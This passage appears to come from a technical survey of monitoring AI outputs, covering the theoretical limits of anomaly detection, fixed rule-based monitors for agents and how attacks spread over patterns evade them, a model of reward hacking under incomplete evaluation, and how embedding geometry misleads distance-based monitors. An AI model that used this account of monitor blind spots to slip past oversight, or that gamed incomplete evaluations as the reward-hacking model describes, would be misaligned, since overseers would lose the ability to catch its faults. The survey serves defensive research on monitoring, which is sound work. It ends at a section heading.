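These calculations are proofs, but the conclusion about anomalies needs a further principle. Le Lan and Dinh state openly that, with unlimited data, an invertible change in how someone records an output should not change whether it is an anomaly. An operator could reject this principle because she chose her encoder to spread outputs out in a meaningful way. That is reasonable, but it makes her choice of encoder part of the definition of an anomaly, and she then has to defend it. She could also compare two densities, such as those of normal outputs and known attacks. Their ratio stays the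 same under any change of variable because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. However, she then needs examples of the fault, or at least a model of it, which anomaly detection was supposed to do without.

The argument applies to continuous data such as embeddings. Text is discrete, and recoding it without loss does not change the probability of an exact string, but a milder version of the problem remains. If a model can express one answer in 1,000 equally likely ways, each wording has only a thousandth of the answer's probability. A monitor that scores exact strings will rate each wording as more anomalous than a stock phrase that the model uses as often as it gives that answer.

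### When normal examples are enough to learn from

A more general question in learning theory is whether any algorithm could learn to recognise anomalies from normal examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier work on this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). "Out-of-distribution" data are drawn from a different distribution than the reference data. The 2024 paper fixes a collection of possible pairs of normal and anomalous distributions, and a class of detectors. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, comes as close as desired to the best detector in the class for every pair in the collection. The number of examples it needs must not depend on the pair.

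One necessary condition concerns the trade-off between errors. Write α for the share of anomalies in the stream. For every α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal data + α × lowest error on anomalies.

A single detector must therefore be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of data at once. This requirement fails when the two kinds overlap. Suppose honest customers and fraudsters both write "please resend the invoice". Whether a detector should flag the message depends on how many of its senders are fraudsters, which can't be learned from honest messages alone. Fang and colleagues prove that if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that don't all flag the same data.

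They prove that even when normal and anomalous data don't overlap, detection is unlearnable under mild conditions if the set of candidate detectors has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that detectors in the set can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of both classes, finite VC dimension makes learning possible. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection of non-overlapping anomalies is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

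Texts of up to 500 tokens are finite in number, so they meet this condition, but this does not help in practice. Without further assumptions, any text missing from the reference data might be an anomaly, so a detector that must catch every anomaly has to flag every text it has not seen word for word. Its false-positive rate is then the probability that a text is not in the reference data, which Good–Turing estimates. For whole answers, that probability is close to 100%.

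Fang and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the case where only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the data are bounded. For each of these distributions, the class must contain a single detector that is nearly optimal on the normal data and on every kind of anomaly that might accompany them. An operator therefore has to limit which anomalies she is looking for before she can have any theoretical guarantee.

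Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of examples depend on the distribution, so the algorithm keeps sampling until it has enough. They prove that OOD detection is then learnable under several assumptions stronger than a lack of overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. They also prove that a lack of overlap alone is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

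| Assumption about normal and anomalous data | Learnable from normal examples? |
|---|---|
| No overlap | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance | Yes |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply one of the two densities varies | Yes |
| No overlap, and normal data with a density on a convex region | Yes, but nobody can fix the number of examples in advance |

For the assumptions marked simply "Yes", the number of examples can be fixed in advance if the normal data lie in a region of known maximum width.

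If a gap of more than distance t separates every anomaly from all normal data, any point within t of a known normal example must be normal. A detector that accepts those points and flags the rest misses no anomalies, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. But normal data could be spread evenly over a huge number of places more than t apart, and the detector would then need an example from most of them to keep false alarms rare. In the worst case, the number of examples needed therefore grows like a covering number. The 3/n rule doesn't need that many because it doesn't identify which outputs are bad.

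Text often violates the assumption of a gap. Frias's audit showed that an instruction and its reversal can lie very close together, so a useful gap would have to be narrower than the distance between them. But the negative theorems concern detectors that must succeed on every pair in a large collection, so they don't show that a given detector will fail on a given stream. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data are better behaved than the worst case.

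### Fixed lists of tests and rules

A developer can avoid defining normality by writing down specific things to check. Yao proves that for any finite list of tests, some policy (a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs) passes them all and still fails elsewhere. The proof constructs a policy that behaves safely on every input except one that the testers left out. The proof is correct and needs almost no assumptions, but it only applies if the list is fixed before someone chooses the policy. If testers draw n inputs at random after that choice, any policy that fails on more than 3/n of inputs has at least a 95% chance of failing a test. Random tests still give little protection against a planted trigger, because they would probably miss the constructed policy's one bad input.

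Yao also proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial. The proof turns a logical formula with m true-or-false variables into a policy that is unsafe whenever the formula is false, so verifying the policy means proving that the formula is always true. The result holds for tolerated failure rates below 2^(−m). With 20 variables, that is about one in a million, which three million random tests without a failure would establish. With 100 variables, it is about 10^(−30), which is too low to establish with any practical amount of sampling.

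In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) studies fixed rules for monitoring agents. Each rule detects a trigger followed within a few steps by a forbidden action, such as looking up a bank balance and then transferring money. Zhang assumes that each rule detects exactly one pattern and that each attack shows at most one, so n rules can catch at most the share of attacks that show the n most common patterns. If attacks are spread evenly over 100 patterns, eight rules catch at most 8% of attacks.

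The theorem follows from its assumptions by simple counting, but rules can be broader than those assumptions allow. The rule "Never send money to an account the user has not named" would block many different routes to the same theft, and the theorem does not limit how many attacks such a rule can catch.

Zhang then connects this bound to entropy, which measures how widely attacks are spread over patterns. Entropy is zero if all attacks share one pattern and log₂ m bits if they are spread evenly over m. Low entropy guarantees that a well-chosen rule can catch many attacks, because the most common pattern accounts for at least 2^(−H) of them when entropy is H. At 0.24 bits, that is at least 85%. High entropy does not guarantee that every single rule catches few attacks, so a corollary in the paper is wrong to imply that one rule catches at most half of them once entropy reaches one bit. If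 one pattern accounts for 60% of attacks and 16 others share the rest equally, entropy is about 2.6 bits, but one rule can still catch 60%.

The experiment ran the same attacks against agents built on eight language models. The monitor used eight rules derived from attacks on one of them, GPT-4o mini. It caught 75% of attacks on DeepSeek's model, where Zhang measured an entropy of 0.19 bits, and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the entropy was 2.81 bits. Across the eight models, the correlation between entropy and the share of attacks caught was −0.87. The two Gemini models are far from the others, but the correlation is even stronger without them, at about −0.96 when calculated from the published numbers.

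Eight models is a very small sample, and Zhang calculated the entropy only from the attacks that the monitor missed, while the theorem concerns all attacks. The numbers for Gemini 2.5 Flash also conflict. Zhang reports that its eight most common patterns cover 27% of attacks. If so, the eighth and every rarer pattern each cover at most 3.4%, and the remaining 73% of attacks would alone contribute more than 3.5 bits of entropy. Zhang reports only 2.81 bits, which is the entropy of seven equally common patterns, and eight rules could cover all seven.

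The raw counts for that model are more informative. Of 135 missed attacks, 54 fell into seven groups and 81 matched no other attack. The Good–Turing estimate therefore gives the next missed attack about a 60% chance of showing a new pattern, which is a good reason to doubt that narrow rules can keep up. Rules derived from Gemini's own attacks caught no more than the old rules. Zhang attributes this to the bound, but the bound was 27% and the old rules caught only 6%, so something else must have prevented an improvement.

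### Optimising against an incomplete evaluation

Gaps in a list of checks do more harm when developers train a system to score well on it. Wang and Huang (2026) model this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, using a method from economics. An output has N qualities, such as accuracy and tone, and the evaluation rewards only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. Each quality has a true value w and, if the evaluation measures it, a reward r. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which rewards drive the agent's behaviour. The agent behaves as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one (1 − λ)w.

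Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities and that the total value of its work falls. For example, suppose that two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, that λ = 1/2, that the reward equals the true value, and that returns grow as the square root of effort. The agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other. Compared with an even split, which would be best, this lowers the unmeasured quality by 37% but the total value by only 5%. The proof shows that some distortion is inevitable in the model, but it doesn't show that the distortion is large.

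They also consider agents with many tools. If each tool needs a check and each pair of tools interacts in a way that needs another, ten tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. Testers who write ten checks per tool could cover everything for ten tools, but only 20% for 100 tools and 2% for 1,000. Coverage shrinks towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the number of pairs. This follows from the assumptions, but a single check on the final result can sometimes cover many pairs.

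Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent feedback on only one dimension. This confuses how many numbers a score contains with what it measures. In their own model, an agent rewarded with one number equal to the true total value of its work would allocate its effort perfectly, so the distortion comes from leaving some qualities out of the score.

Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking grows without bound as coverage shrinks. This does not follow either, because they assume without proof that distortion rises steadily with the share of unmeasured qualities. In the square-root example, the loss is 5% when the evaluation measures one of two qualities, but only about 0.5% when it measures one of 100 at the same reward, because the agent has only one quality to favour. The loss would grow if developers put a much larger reward on that quality. Wang and Huang also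 suggest that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself, but they clearly label this a conjecture.

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as several agents, including people, trying to reach approximate agreement on many objectives. It proves that the communication this requires unavoidably becomes large as the number of objectives or agents grows. It also argues that finite samples from a large space of states will systematically miss rare states with high losses. A set of n random samples misses a state of probability q with probability about e^(−nq), so a million samples from a million equally likely states miss about 37% of them. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. If those make up 1% of traffic, testers who sample only from them get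 100 times as many relevant examples from the same number of samples.

### Are safe systems too rare to find?

Yao makes the much stronger claim that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a plane. Yao argues that random initial parameters will miss such a set and that training will almost surely never reach it.

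The claim fails even without considering training. Yao tries to prove that arbitrarily small changes can make any safe parameter setting unsafe, but this is true only at the edge of the safe set. The proof assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the parameters, so a setting with a positive margin stays safe under every sufficiently small change. It therefore lies inside a small ball of safe settings, which has positive volume. For example, consider a network with output w·max(0, x) + b for inputs x between −1 and 1, and call a setting unsafe if the output exceeds zero for any of these inputs. Every setting with w between −1 and 1 and b below −2 is safe, and these settings fill a strip of the (w, b) plane.

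Yao's simulation also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as support, and separately claims that the measure-zero result extends to policies with small but non-zero error rates. But if such policies had measure zero, random draws would practically never include one, let alone 186. The proof of the extension mistakenly treats the policies with error rates up to some level as a subset of those that meet a stricter limit, when the stricter set is the subset.

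Some safe sets could still have no volume, because requiring a quantity to equal an exact value removes a dimension, whereas requiring it to stay below a limit usually leaves room on one side. Even if the safe set had no volume, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because training does not pick parameters at random. For example, a training loss of (a − 1)² + (b − 2)², where a and b are the parameters, is zero only at a single point, which has no area. Yet gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, approaches that point from any starting point if the steps are small enough. With a step size of one half, it reaches the point in one step.

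Yao assumes as an axiom that the path of training avoids thin sets. Yao justifies this on the grounds that a typical smooth curve misses them, but a curve that follows the slope of a loss towards its minimum isn't typical in this sense. Choosing parameters at random also practically never produces a network that writes grammatical English, yet developers routinely train such networks. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a similar restriction on the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. Those theorems assume that every possible problem is equally likely, and some algorithms do better than others when problems have structure.

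However, training optimises only what its loss measures. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, a training set of 100,000 independent inputs has only about a 10% chance of including such an input. If it includes none, the loss does not directly penalise the failure, and whether the network avoids it depends on how the network generalises from the examples in the training data.

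## How distances behave inside trained models

Random Gaussian points vary equally in every direction, but embeddings of real text vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others. This makes distances between texts more informative than the formulas for random points suggest. But a few directions can also determine the result of most comparisons, even if they are unrelated to a fault.

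### How many directions text occupies

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours. Suppose that the points around some text fill d dimensions evenly, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that r₁ is below t·r₂ is t^d. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d. The TwoNN estimator, one of two that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to six models, uses this fact on a sample of n points:

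d ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

If the logarithms average 0.1, for example, the estimate is 10.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 20-token passages through five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors with GRIDE, which compares the distances from each point to its kth and 2kth nearest neighbours. Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise. The vectors contain 4,096 numbers, but their estimated intrinsic dimension was only on the order of 10.

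Variations on a single text also occupy few dimensions. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), a model wrote thousands of variations on a medical text, and an encoder turned each into an embedding of 768 numbers. Reconstructing the differences between these embeddings with little error required 10 to 21 dimensions when Mistral-7B wrote the variations and 4 to 32 when Llama-3.2-1B did, depending on how much randomness was allowed in the choice of words. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimated that 300-number embeddings of single words occupy 10 to 30 dimensions, far fewer than random vectors of the same length.

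These low dimensions help a monitor rank a point's neighbours by distance. In ten dimensions, the 200th neighbour is about 7% farther away than the 100th, because 2^(1/10) is about 1.07. In 4,096 dimensions, it would be less than 0.02% farther away, and a trivial change in wording could reverse the order of the two.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are shaky because they can depend on how words are sampled. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns seemed to have the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the comparison used 25 words of each type, with 400 examples per word and similar word frequencies, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

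GRIDE's estimate depends on which points count as neighbours. Suppose 10,000 examples consist of 100 words in 100 contexts each. A point's 16 nearest neighbours will mostly be the same word in other contexts, so the estimate reflects how context changes one word. With k set to 128, the neighbourhood also includes other words, because each word has only 99 other examples, and the estimate reflects how different words are arranged. An operator whose logs contain thousands of near-copies of a stock answer would have the same problem, since an estimate from a small neighbourhood would reflect variation within that answer and little of the rest of the traffic.

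Estimators of intrinsic dimension can also disagree. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) found that TwoNN did not consistently rise and fall with the other estimators on embeddings from the encoder RoBERTa.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these methods do not track the true intrinsic dimension. Nearly every layer of a neural network stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which cannot raise the dimension of the data, just as stretching a line cannot turn it into a surface. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of the language and image models they examined, because near and far neighbours move apart by similar amounts, which pushes the ratio of their distances towards 1. They add that the true dimension is zero for language models, because a finite vocabulary can only produce separate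 points.

Their proof is a serious problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the shape of a model's representations, but it matters less for monitoring. A monitor that ranks neighbours depends on the ratios between distances, and the estimators measure those ratios whether or not they reveal a true dimension. An operator should still measure the ratios on her own traffic, using about as many neighbours as her monitor does.

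### When a few coordinates decide the score

Schulte and Rügamer also measured the average cosine similarity between unrelated Wikipedia passages. It was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 and Mistral but about 0.8 in Pythia, a research model of similar size. A cutoff chosen for one model therefore can't safely be reused for another. At a cutoff of 0.60, for example, most unrelated passages would count as similar in Pythia but as different in the other two.

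Sometimes a single coordinate largely determines the cosine similarity between two embeddings. For example, each embedding might have 768 numbers, of which 767 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the last is either 50 or −50. Its squared length is about 767 + 2,500 = 3,267, with the 2,500 coming from the large coordinate. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of about 0.77 if their large coordinates have the same sign and −0.77 if they don't. With the same sign, the cosine would still be about 0.53 even if the other 767 numbers in the two embeddings were exact negatives of each other.

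Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, describe earlier work on "rogue dimensions", coordinates that dominate cosine similarity but have little influence on the model's own decisions. A monitor that relies on cosine similarity would miss a fault that appears only in the other coordinates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking how unevenly an encoder uses its directions before relying on cosine similarity. This check takes little computation and is worth doing.

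Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs in which words had the same meaning, where each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower. An innocent repetition of a common word could therefore fall below a cutoff that a rare word would clear.

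### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that training can leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined. They study recommender systems that represent each user and item as a vector. The system predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, where the a's are the user's coordinates and the b's are the item's.

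Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If we divide the second coordinate of every item by 10 and multiply the second coordinate of every user by 10, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the system's recommendations. But the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. If we rescale the first coordinate instead, they become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98. The cosine can therefore indicate that the same two items are nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite, without any change in the recommendations.

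The penalty that keeps the learned numbers small determines whether training fixes their scale. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, rescaling their dimensions in a way that preserves the product leaves the training objective unchanged but can change the cosines. When there are as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes every item similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues point out that they may still not be the best measure of meaning.

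They prove this only for linear models but expect similar or larger problems in deep ones. The same freedom to rescale exists at the output of a language model, which computes the probability of each next token from the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. Multiplying one coordinate of the context vector by a number and dividing the same coordinate of every token vector by that number leaves every probability unchanged. Training settles on some scale, but the prediction objective alone doesn't favour one at which cosine similarity matches similarity in meaning.

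*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring cosines. If training keeps all vectors at length 1, the ambiguity disappears, because rescaling a coordinate would generally change those lengths. This is right, but normalising the vectors only after ordinary dot-product training does not help. Cosine similarity already divides by their lengths, so the example would still give 0.98. Cosine similarity is therefore more reliable for a monitor when the vectors come from an encoder trained with it than when they come from inside a language model.

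### Hubs in language models

Hubs can make a monitor match unrelated outputs to the same example, but some hubs are useful. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five language models, counting a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They used 50,000 passages each from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a broad mixture of texts. Each passage was 20 words or punctuation marks long.

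They first examined how the model itself compares a passage with each token in its vocabulary. They defined the distance as 1 − p, where p is the model's probability that the token comes next. In a vocabulary of v tokens the probabilities add up to 1, so the average distance is 1 − 1/v however many dimensions the vectors have. The variance of the distances is the average squared difference between the probabilities and 1/v. It approaches zero only if the model's predictions approach a uniform guess, so by Durrant and Kabán's theorem these distances do not concentrate as dimensions are added. Most tokens are still at a distance close to 1 from any passage, and the contrast comes from the few likely tokens, which are closer.

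Every model still had hubs, with at least one token among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. The biggest hubs were line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". On the Pile passages, the number of times a hub appeared in Pythia's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the Pile, but only 0.25 with its frequency in the books. The hubs therefore depend on the kind of text the model is given. When Pythia's top prediction for a Pile passage was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. These hubs are not errors, although their higher accuracy may only reflect that frequent tokens are easier to predict.

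Nielsen and colleagues then compared passages with passages and tokens with tokens. Researchers and monitors often make these comparisons, although the models do not use them to make predictions.

| What is compared | Do distances concentrate? | Skewness of neighbour counts | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with token, by probability | No | 41 to 90 | Frequent, plausible next tokens |
| Passage with passage, by Euclidean distance | Yes, in all five models, but loosely | 3 to 43 | Passages unrelated to their neighbours |
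| Token with token, by Euclidean distance | In Pythia and OPT, but not in OLMo, Mistral or Llama | 28 to 134 | Mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces |

No two book passages in Pythia were closer than 15, and only two distances were below 20. This gap near zero is a sign of concentration, though the distances were more spread out than those between Gaussian points. Distances between tokens in Llama had no such gap, yet one token was a hub, among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 75,000 others. An operator therefore can't rule out harmful hubs by checking that distances are well spread.

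To separate meaningful hubs from what they call nuisance hubs, the researchers checked whether the hubs followed word frequency and read examples of their neighbours. The junk tokens showed no useful correlation with frequency, and hub passages were neighbours of texts on unrelated subjects. Reading examples takes judgement, though the difference between "the" and a run of 44 spaces is easy to see. A monitor's operator can do the same by finding the reference examples that match the most outputs and reading those outputs.

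Scaling all the passage vectors to length 1, which amounts to ranking by cosine similarity, roughly halved the skewness in Pythia and lowered it somewhat in Llama, but made almost no difference in OLMo and OPT. The published skewness for Mistral is 70.69 in all three collections, which must be a mistake, because its largest hub had at most 596 neighbours, too few to produce such a high value.

### Hubs among sentence embeddings

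Monitors more often use encoders built for comparing texts. Sentence-BERT, for example, fine-tunes a language model so that sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Nielsen and Hansen first simulated Gaussian points in three increasing numbers of dimensions and found skewness of −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62. When they scaled the points to length 1, the skewness was only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37. Scaling puts all points at the same distance from the centre, so none can become a hub by being closer to it, as happens in Gaussian data.

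Real embeddings gave less consistent results. One of the paper's own encoders, trained with vectors of length 1, had a hubness skewness of 8.79 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. Four public encoders had values from 6.6 to 11.5 on the same posts, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. All four were trained on Yahoo Answers, which may explain the low value there. Since hubness was also low on the news articles, the kind of text seems to matter too.

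Part of the problem on 20 Newsgroups may come from 268 posts that are empty or contain only spaces. In the embedding Nielsen and Hansen inspected, 252 of these were not neighbours of any other post, while ten were neighbours of more than 100 others. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so the software has to choose each blank post's ten neighbours from 267 equally close posts, and it probably chose the same ten almost every time. Chatbot logs contain many identical refusals and greetings, so an operator should remove duplicates before counting hubs.

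### Why apparent structure needs a random baseline

Patterns that look meaningful in a representation can appear for any data. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examines a claim that related concepts have a special geometry in the model Gemma-2B. In the original work, the direction for "animal" was perpendicular to the direction that separates mammals from other animals, and categories of animal formed simplices, the many-dimensional equivalents of triangles and tetrahedra. The original researchers had first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

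The critics repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, such as one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These also produced perpendicular directions and simplices, as did replacing the trained token vectors with a matrix of random numbers. Random vectors in many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and whitening pushes vectors further towards being perpendicular. The simplices are also unsurprising, because a few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form one, just as three random points on a sheet of paper almost always form a triangle.

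Someone who builds a monitor from 100 labelled outputs in a 768-dimensional space can almost always find a flat boundary that perfectly separates the good from the bad, even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect separation is therefore no evidence that the monitor has learned anything. To check whether it has, she can shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis, or test the boundary on outputs she did not use to draw it. Cheng and colleagues did a similar check by running their models on shuffled text. This greatly reduced the peak they had found in the middle layers, which suggests that the peak reflects something about language.

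### Curved representations

Straight-line distance can also mislead when a model represents a quantity along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the counts lay along a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix. When the researchers replaced a vector's position in those six dimensions with the position for another count, the model changed where it predicted a line break, so it uses this representation.

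Nearby counts have similar vectors. As the difference between two counts grows, their cosine similarity falls below zero, then becomes positive again. Two very different line lengths can therefore have more similar vectors than two closer ones. The researchers explain this pattern as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while placing them all along a straight line would not keep them distinct enough.

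Straight-line distance can still rank gaps correctly on some curves. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that language models represent the months of the year as a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, January and July would be 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the circle, while neighbouring months would be about 0.52 apart either way. Straight-line distance would understate the larger gaps but keep them in the right order, whereas on a rippled curve it can get the order wrong too.

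When a model's representations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them can also pass through points that match no normal output. Goodfire trained a small model on pictures of a car in a valley and found that the car's positions formed a curve in its representation. Moving the representation in a straight line from one position to another often produced garbled pictures, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. A monitor that measures distance from the average of many normal outputs may likewise be measuring from a point that corresponds to no possible output.

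A linear regression could still predict the character count from Claude's internal vectors, accounting for 98.5% of its variation. The vectors therefore contained the information, but comparing them by cosine would have distorted it. Character counts are unusually easy to study because researchers know the correct count for each token. They have no such measure for harmful intent, so they would find it much harder to notice if a model represented it along a curve.

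### How one character can reverse a command

The Unix command `find logs -mtime +30 -delete` deletes log files that last changed more than 30 days ago. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes it delete the recent files instead. Distance is a poor measure of how much this change matters. In a simplified encoder that gives each token its own perpendicular vector of length 1 and adds them up, changing one token in a command of ten different tokens gives a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two versions. If the command is part of a script with 100 different tokens, the similarity rises to 0.99.

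"Remove any log nobody has touched for a month" means much the same as the original command but shares hardly any tokens with it, so their similarity is close to zero. Any cutoff that accepts this harmless rewording will also accept the reversal. The problem is even worse when two arguments are swapped. `cp backup.db live.db` restores a database from its backup, while `cp live.db backup.db` overwrites the backup. Both commands contain the same tokens, so the simplified encoder gives them a similarity of exactly 1.

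Real encoders account for word order and context, so their errors need not be as extreme, but the measured examples show the same tendency. Frias measured 0.96 for the reversed drug instruction, which is about what the simplified encoder would give for one changed token in 25. For commands, an operator can avoid the problem by having software parse the text and check each argument against a rule, but ordinary prose is much harder to check this way.

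### Remedies and their evidence

Whitening shrinks dominant coordinates. In the example with one coordinate at 50 or −50, that coordinate would count no more than the others. Nielsen and Hansen cite earlier work in which a trained transformation gave BERT embeddings a similarly even spread and improved comparisons of meaning. However, the critics of concept geometry found that after whitening, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, when one would expect them to be roughly opposite. Losing that kind of contrast would be a problem for a monitor that has to tell "approve" from "reject".

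Other methods aim to reduce hubs. Local scaling divides the squared distance between two points by the product of their typical distances to their own neighbours, so a point that is close to everything becomes relatively more distant. Mutual proximity converts a distance into the probability that each of two points is the other's nearest neighbour. Nielsen and Hansen cite a review covering many kinds of data that ranked both among the best ways to reduce hubs.

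In their own tests, the best method combined mutual proximity with a step called f-norm, which replaces the values in each coordinate with values from a bell curve, keeping their order, and then scales each vector to length 1. On 20 Newsgroups, the combination reduced the skewness of the four public encoders to about 2 and cut errors in classifying posts by 7% to 9%. For the most accurate encoder, the error rate fell from 29.5% to 27.2%, a modest gain for a monitor that labels an output by its nearest examples. On the news articles and Yahoo questions, where hubness was already low, the combination made almost no difference.

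These methods may make a monitor worse at detecting new kinds of output. Suppose a normal output is 10 from its nearest reference example, and the typical neighbour distance is also 10 for both. A strange output is 30 from the nearest example and has a typical neighbour distance of 30. Its squared distance is nine times as large as the normal output's, but after local scaling the values are 10²/(10 × 10) = 1 and 30²/(30 × 10) = 3, so local scaling has removed much of the evidence that the output is strange. F-norm has a similar effect because it pulls even the most extreme value in a coordinate back to the edge of a bell curve. An operator may need corrected distances to label known faults and uncorrected distances to detect new faults.

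The other approach is to train the distance for the task. Steck and colleagues suggest training with cosine similarity if the system will later use it, which removes a known mismatch. But the benefits of training may not carry over to other texts. The public Sentence-BERT encoders had low hubness on Yahoo Answers, which was in their training data, and high hubness on 20 Newsgroups, which was not. An operator can train an encoder on pairs of reversed instructions, but then has to test it on kinds of reversal missing from those pairs.

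## Laboratory tests of anomaly detection

In a laboratory test of anomaly detection, a researcher fits a detector to one collection of data, then gives it a mix of new items from that collection and items from elsewhere. She knows where each item came from, so she can measure how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. Much of the research since 2018 responds to a failure first reported that year in such tests on images.

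### Unfamiliar images that scored as more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models to estimate the probability density of images. They trained one model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN, another collection. People can easily tell the two collections apart, so a detector that flags low-density images should have flagged the house numbers.

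The main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, an invertible function that turns an image into a list of numbers meant to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is the Gaussian density of those numbers times the factor by which the function stretches or squeezes volume near that image. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density.

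CIFAR-10 photographs that the model had not trained on averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model assigned a house number a likelihood about 2^3300 times that of a photograph of the kind it had trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.83 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.96). However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

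Two other kinds of model failed in the same way, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. The volume factor seemed to cause the gap in the original flow, but a version with the same factor for every image also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers.

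Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the spread of the pixel values. Under a Gaussian with variance s², data that have the same mean as the Gaussian and variance v get an average log density of

constant − v / (2s²),

so less varied data score higher, whatever they depict. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less in all three colour channels. The researchers also moved the pixels of both collections towards mid-grey, and the likelihood rose as this account predicts. Their derivation for flows is a rough approximation and covers only the version with a constant volume factor, but the greying experiment is good evidence that spread matters.

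### Competing explanations

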